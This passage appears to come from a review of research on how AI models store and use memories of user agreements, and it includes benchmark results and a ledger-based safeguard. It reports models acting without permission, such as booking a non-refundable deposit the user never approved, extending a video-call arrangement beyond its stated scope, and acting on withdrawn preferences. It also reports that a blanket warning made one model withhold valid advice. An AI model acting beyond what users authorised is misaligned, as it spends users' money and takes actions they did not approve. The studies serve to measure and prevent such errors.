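More capable models don't automatically write complete notes either. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on remembering facts about the user, such as "the user is an accountant", and how a particular agent should work with that user, such as "send the user a draft before the final version". GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers supplied the right notes, but only 70.4% when it had to write, update and search its own.

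GPT-5.6 Sol captured only 13.4% of the entries that the annotators thought each conversation should produce, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured 24.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the practical loss, since GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have answered 70% of the questions if it had lost 87% of what mattered. But its accuracy still fell from 96.3% to 70.4% when it depended on its own notes.

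### Finding the proposal without the reply

A-Mem, which stores conversations as linked notes, rarely lost the user's response when it stored a conversation. Chen and colleagues could tell from 94% of its stored memories whether the user had accepted, but they could never tell from the five notes it retrieved for a new request.

In one scenario, the assistant proposes that it handle returns within 30 days without asking first. The user later wants to return four scarves. A search for notes about scarves and returns is unlikely to find the reply "Perfect, make that the default", because short replies seldom mention their subject. None of the five notes that A-Mem retrieved contained the proposal or the reply, so each model acted the same way whether or not the user had accepted. Three models always asked first, and Gemini always went ahead without asking.

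A memory system can avoid this problem by storing the proposal and the reply in one entry. A search for "return" would then find both.

The researchers also classified the errors by the step at which information about acceptance or scope became unavailable. The figures are shares of each system's errors.

| Memory | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available but not used | Other or unclear |
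|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

Fixing the step where a system lost the information wouldn't necessarily correct the decision. Even if LangMem had written better notes, the model might still have failed to use the information, as models often did when they could read the full conversations.

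### Having the right note and ignoring it

In another scenario, the assistant suggests turning on video for future calls, and the user answers, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." Later the user asks for a call with Leah or, in a separate test, with their editor, Priya. All four models could read the original conversations, and all arranged a video call with Leah, but three also arranged one with Priya without asking. DeepSeek's model mentioned the earlier restriction but still arranged a video call with Priya.

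Written labels can fail in the same way. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write each memory as a claim with its evidence, scope and status. They then tested, with ten questions of each type, whether two larger models used these fields.

| What the user had done | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced an old preference with a new one | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
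| Limited a preference to occasions with their partner, then asked about being alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Withdrawn a preference | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All ten memories about withdrawn preferences correctly recorded the withdrawal, yet the models nearly always used those preferences anyway, answering only one or two of the ten questions correctly. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but this is a clear failure. The models did much better with replaced preferences, possibly because a new preference gives them something else to act on.

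Deleting the old entry would create a different problem, because the assistant may need a record of what to avoid. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a user asks the assistant to forget that they prefer modernist architecture. The record of this request helped the assistant recognize and avoid three suggestions that alluded to modernism in different words. But one stored record still described the preference in full, which is hard to reconcile with a request to forget it. The assistant can keep an old entry as history when someone has merely changed their mind, but if they ask it to forget something, it should keep as little as possible, perhaps only the topic to avoid.

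*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that retrieval isn't enough. It examines errors in which an agent wrongly follows a user's old belief or preference, or chooses the wrong memory. With a small Qwen model and three memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

Old and new preferences were especially hard to tell apart. The model answered 53% of the questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, and 26% when it also retrieved the old one. The two groups contained different questions, so the old preference may not account for the whole difference. Still, a memory system could reasonably archive old versions and give the acting model only the current one, unless the user asks about the past.

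A general warning is a poor substitute for a status label. When Xiang and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to use memories only where appropriate, it got better at putting evidence above the user's old opinions but did 13 to 21 percentage points worse on tasks that called for personal advice. The warning made the model less likely to use any memory, including the valid ones.

### Adding the text without the status

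One might expect that an assistant would make better decisions if its memory contained more of what the two parties had said. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the text of the assistant's proposals to each system's memory. They then added whether the user had accepted each one. These are the shares of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash carried out:

| Memory | Original notes | With the proposal's text | With its text and status |
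|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 26% | 53% | 29% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 52% | 31% |
| MemOS | 34% | 46% | 30% |
| LangMem | 27% | 55% | 34% |

Adding the text of a suggestion to the notes without its status made unauthorized action more common in all four systems. In one example, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically, and the user had never agreed. The assistant later received a booking request that involved a non-refundable $95 deposit. Three models asked for confirmation when they had the original notes from MemOS, but all three made the booking when the suggestion was added. When the notes also included the suggestion's status, two of the three asked for confirmation again.

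Adding the status mostly undid the damage, but Mem0 and LangMem still did slightly better with their original notes. A model can't mistakenly carry out a proposal it was never given. For the workshop, this means that an assistant should either store a proposal with its status or leave it out of its notes.

How much the status helped also depended on the model. In a separate test that began with only the proposals in memory, adding their status raised DeepSeek's acceptance score from 0.07 to 0.41 and its scope score from 0.12 to 0.42, while Gemini's scores stayed near zero. Then adding instructions on how to act on each status lowered both of DeepSeek's scores slightly.

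Reasoning before answering helped DeepSeek more when it had the status of the proposals as well as their text. Its acceptance score rose from 0.43 to 0.73 with the status included, but only from 0.04 to 0.07 with the text alone.

### The Grounding Layer

These results suggest that an assistant needs both a record of what the user accepted and something that makes it consult the record. Chen and colleagues built an add-on called the Grounding Layer that provides both. It works with existing models and memory systems and requires no training.

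The first part of the memory is a ledger of arrangements, which a language model updates after each conversation. Each entry contains the proposed action, who proposed it, its status and scope, any earlier version, and the passage that supports the entry. The status can be confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. A proposal by the assistant stays pending until the user accepts it.

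The second part checks the ledger before the assistant does anything with side effects, such as sending a message or making a purchase. The model identifies the relevant entry and judges whether the action falls within that entry's scope. Under fixed rules, the assistant may then go ahead if the arrangement is confirmed but has to ask if it is pending or rejected. If the assistant is blocked twice in a row, it loses access to the tool and has to reply to the user.

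If the first check allows the action, the third part retrieves the six most relevant exchanges from the original dialogue and checks them for proposals, changes or limits that the ledger may have missed. Each exchange includes the assistant's message and the user's answer, so a search that finds a proposal also finds the response to it.

The Grounding Layer raised the acceptance score with every memory system and both models on which the researchers tested it.

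| Memory | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Mem0 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| A-Mem | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| MemOS | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| LangMem | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The assistants also acted without permission far less often. When the user had ignored a proposal or the request fell outside its scope, the share of cases in which DeepSeek with LangMem acted anyway fell from 30% to 9%. For Qwen, it fell from 44% to 8%.

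The researchers removed parts of the LangMem version one at a time to find out which mattered. Without either check, the share of correct actions fell by 7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 12 for Qwen. Qwen also carried out ignored proposals 23 points more often. Giving a model the ledger to read is therefore much less effective than making it check the ledger before it acts. Removing only the return to the original dialogue lowered the share of correct actions by 8 points for Qwen but just 1 for DeepSeek.

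The evidence for the ledger itself is weaker. Another comparison tested a version without the ledger that kept the same rules and could still search the original dialogue. With MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek's acceptance score from 0.27 to 0.44 and its scope score from 0.37 to 0.57. For Qwen, the acceptance score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 and the scope score fell from 0.60 to 0.57, but either change could be due to chance.

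Even with the full Grounding Layer, both models still made at least one mistake in 43% of the scope pairs with MemOS. A rule that enforces "only calls with Leah" works only if the model correctly judges whether the new call is with Leah, and many limits are vaguer than a person's name.

The system also lets the original action go ahead if the ledger check breaks down, which seems wrong for payments. The design keeps a technical fault from stopping the assistant, but if the check breaks down before a non-refundable deposit, the assistant should ask the user whether to proceed.

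### Acceptance in real conversations

In the synthetic test histories, users either agree explicitly or change the subject completely, so acceptance is clearer than it usually is. The ledger's statuses also match the test conditions closely, so the Grounding Layer may do less well where replies are harder to classify. The four models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models might use the same notes better.

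Chen and colleagues also examined how users responded outside the test, using 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat. Users explicitly accepted only 7% and accepted another 2% with a limit. They accepted 41% implicitly, by continuing with the proposed activity. They did not react to 24%, and they changed or rejected the rest.

Implicit acceptance often settles what to do now but not what to do in future. In one scenario, the assistant proposes to register the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user is evidently happy to attend in person this time, but that doesn't mean the assistant should always choose in-person sessions.

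The researchers tested a DeepSeek model on 40 histories of this kind. At the next opportunity, it acted without asking in 31% of cases, the same rate as when the user had ignored the proposal. In those cases it behaved as if there were a standing arrangement, which neither situation establishes. Treating the two alike could be sensible if the model asked in both. After explicit acceptance, it acted without asking in 43% of cases. LangMem also recorded a general preference after 79% of the implicit acceptances and 77% of the ignored proposals.

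A ledger could handle these replies with one more status, "accepted for this occasion". The assistant would then register the user for the session and ask, "Should I choose in-person sessions in future too?"

### Choosing a form for the record

Even a record with the right statuses can mix up who said what. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, compared several ways of storing what two people have established in a conversation. In the dialogues, the speakers either move through different rooms trying to find each other or compare two slightly different pictures. The researchers wrote 400 questions that refer back to something indirectly, such as "the sofa in the second house that I visited". Changing "I" to "you" can change the answer, so a model has to remember which speaker saw what.

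They tested these forms with Llama 3.1 8B:

- the full conversation;
- a running summary;
- overlapping excerpts of seven messages each, of which the system retrieves the three most relevant;
- a structured record of objects, their properties and relations, who mentioned them and when.

The table gives the average share of correct answers across the four types of question, as judged by another language model. The scores for the excerpts come from the better of two search methods.

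| Stored form | Rooms | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| Summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Excerpts | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Structured record | 30.5% | 16.5% |

The structured record worked nearly as well as the full conversation for the rooms, but no better than a summary for the pictures, because the model often merged the two speakers' pictures into one. Models made a similar mistake when one speaker, whose room had a teddy bear, asked whether the other's room had one too and the other said no. When asked later, models tended to say that the first speaker's room had no teddy bear, because they remembered the word but assigned it to the wrong room.

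Mohapatra and colleagues then gave the model the full conversation, a few worked examples and an instruction to keep each speaker's information separate. Its average rose to 50.5% for the rooms and 47.5% for the pictures. They also trained a model to invent its own record format, rewarding it whenever another part of the system answered correctly. It produced vague summaries, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This was partly because the reward often didn't reflect how good the record was, but the result gives no reason to replace fixed fields with free text.

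The model is old and small, and the dialogues are short games, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The errors are still relevant to planning, because a model that merges two similar pictures may also merge two estimates of attendance. A record therefore needs a separate field for who holds each item. Every shortened form also did worse than the full conversation, so each entry should link to the original message.

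### The workshop as a stored record

The following record illustrates how the workshop notes might look on 17 March. No system in these studies produced it.

| No. | Kind | Holder | Content | Status | Scope | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared fact | Both | The budget is 8,000 euros | Settled | This workshop | User's message, confirmed by the assistant | 1 March |
| 2 | Preference | User | The library over the college, if no more than 50 people come | Current | This workshop | User's message | 3 March |
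| 3 | Judgment | Assistant | The college is more practical because its rooms are larger | Current, not shared by the user | Practicality only | Published room sizes | 4 March |
| 4 | Claim | User | About 40 people will come | Disputed, see 5 | Attendance on the day | User's message | 16 March |
| 5 | Claim | Assistant | About 60 people will come | Disputed, see 4 | Attendance on the day | Registration report | 16 March |
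| 6 | Open issue | Nobody has an answer | Does the library have step-free access? | Waiting for a reply | Needed by 20 April | Assistant's email to the library | 12 March |
| 7 | Working assumption | Both | The library has steps at the door | In use until 6 has an answer | Ramp quote only | Agreed in the chat | 12 March |
| 8 | Undertaking | Assistant | Request a booking at the library | In progress | This workshop | User's request and the assistant's reply | 17 March |
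| 9 | Authorization | User, with the treasurer's approval | Pay a deposit of up to 500 euros | Not yet used | The library, one payment | User's message and the treasurer's email | 17 March |
| 10 | Standing arrangement | Nobody yet; proposed by the assistant | Add a lunch to the order for each new registration | Proposed, no response | None agreed | Assistant's message; the user replied about parking | 17 March |

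If someone registers on 18 March, the assistant has to ask the user about the extra lunch, because row 10 is only a proposal.

| What the user says | Rows that change | Rows that might seem to change but don't |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, do that from now on" | 10: both now hold it, its status is "accepted", its scope is lunches for this workshop, and its source includes the user's reply | 4: the user still expects 40 people |
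| "Yes, but check with me above 50" | 10: as above, but the scope is "up to 50 lunches" | 5: the assistant still expects 60 people |
| After accepting: "Actually, always ask me first" | 10: "replaced", with the date; a new row 11 says that the assistant asks before each change | 9: the permission to pay the deposit has nothing to do with lunches |
| "I'd rather have the college now" | 2: "replaced", with a new row for the new preference; 8: ended, with a new task to cancel any reservation; 6, 7 and 9: closed, since they concern only the library | 3: the assistant's reasons are the same as before |

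If the treasurer has to approve the extra lunches, the source in row 10 should include that approval as well as the user's reply.

The second answer matters when the 51st person registers. Because the scope column records the limit, the assistant asks before ordering another lunch, and the user learns that their estimate of 40 was too low. Without the limit, the assistant would order the lunch and could cite the user's "yes" as permission.

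The last answer changes the most rows, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to pay the college. Before paying a deposit there, the assistant needs a new entry like row 9, with the college in the scope column and a new approval from the treasurer.
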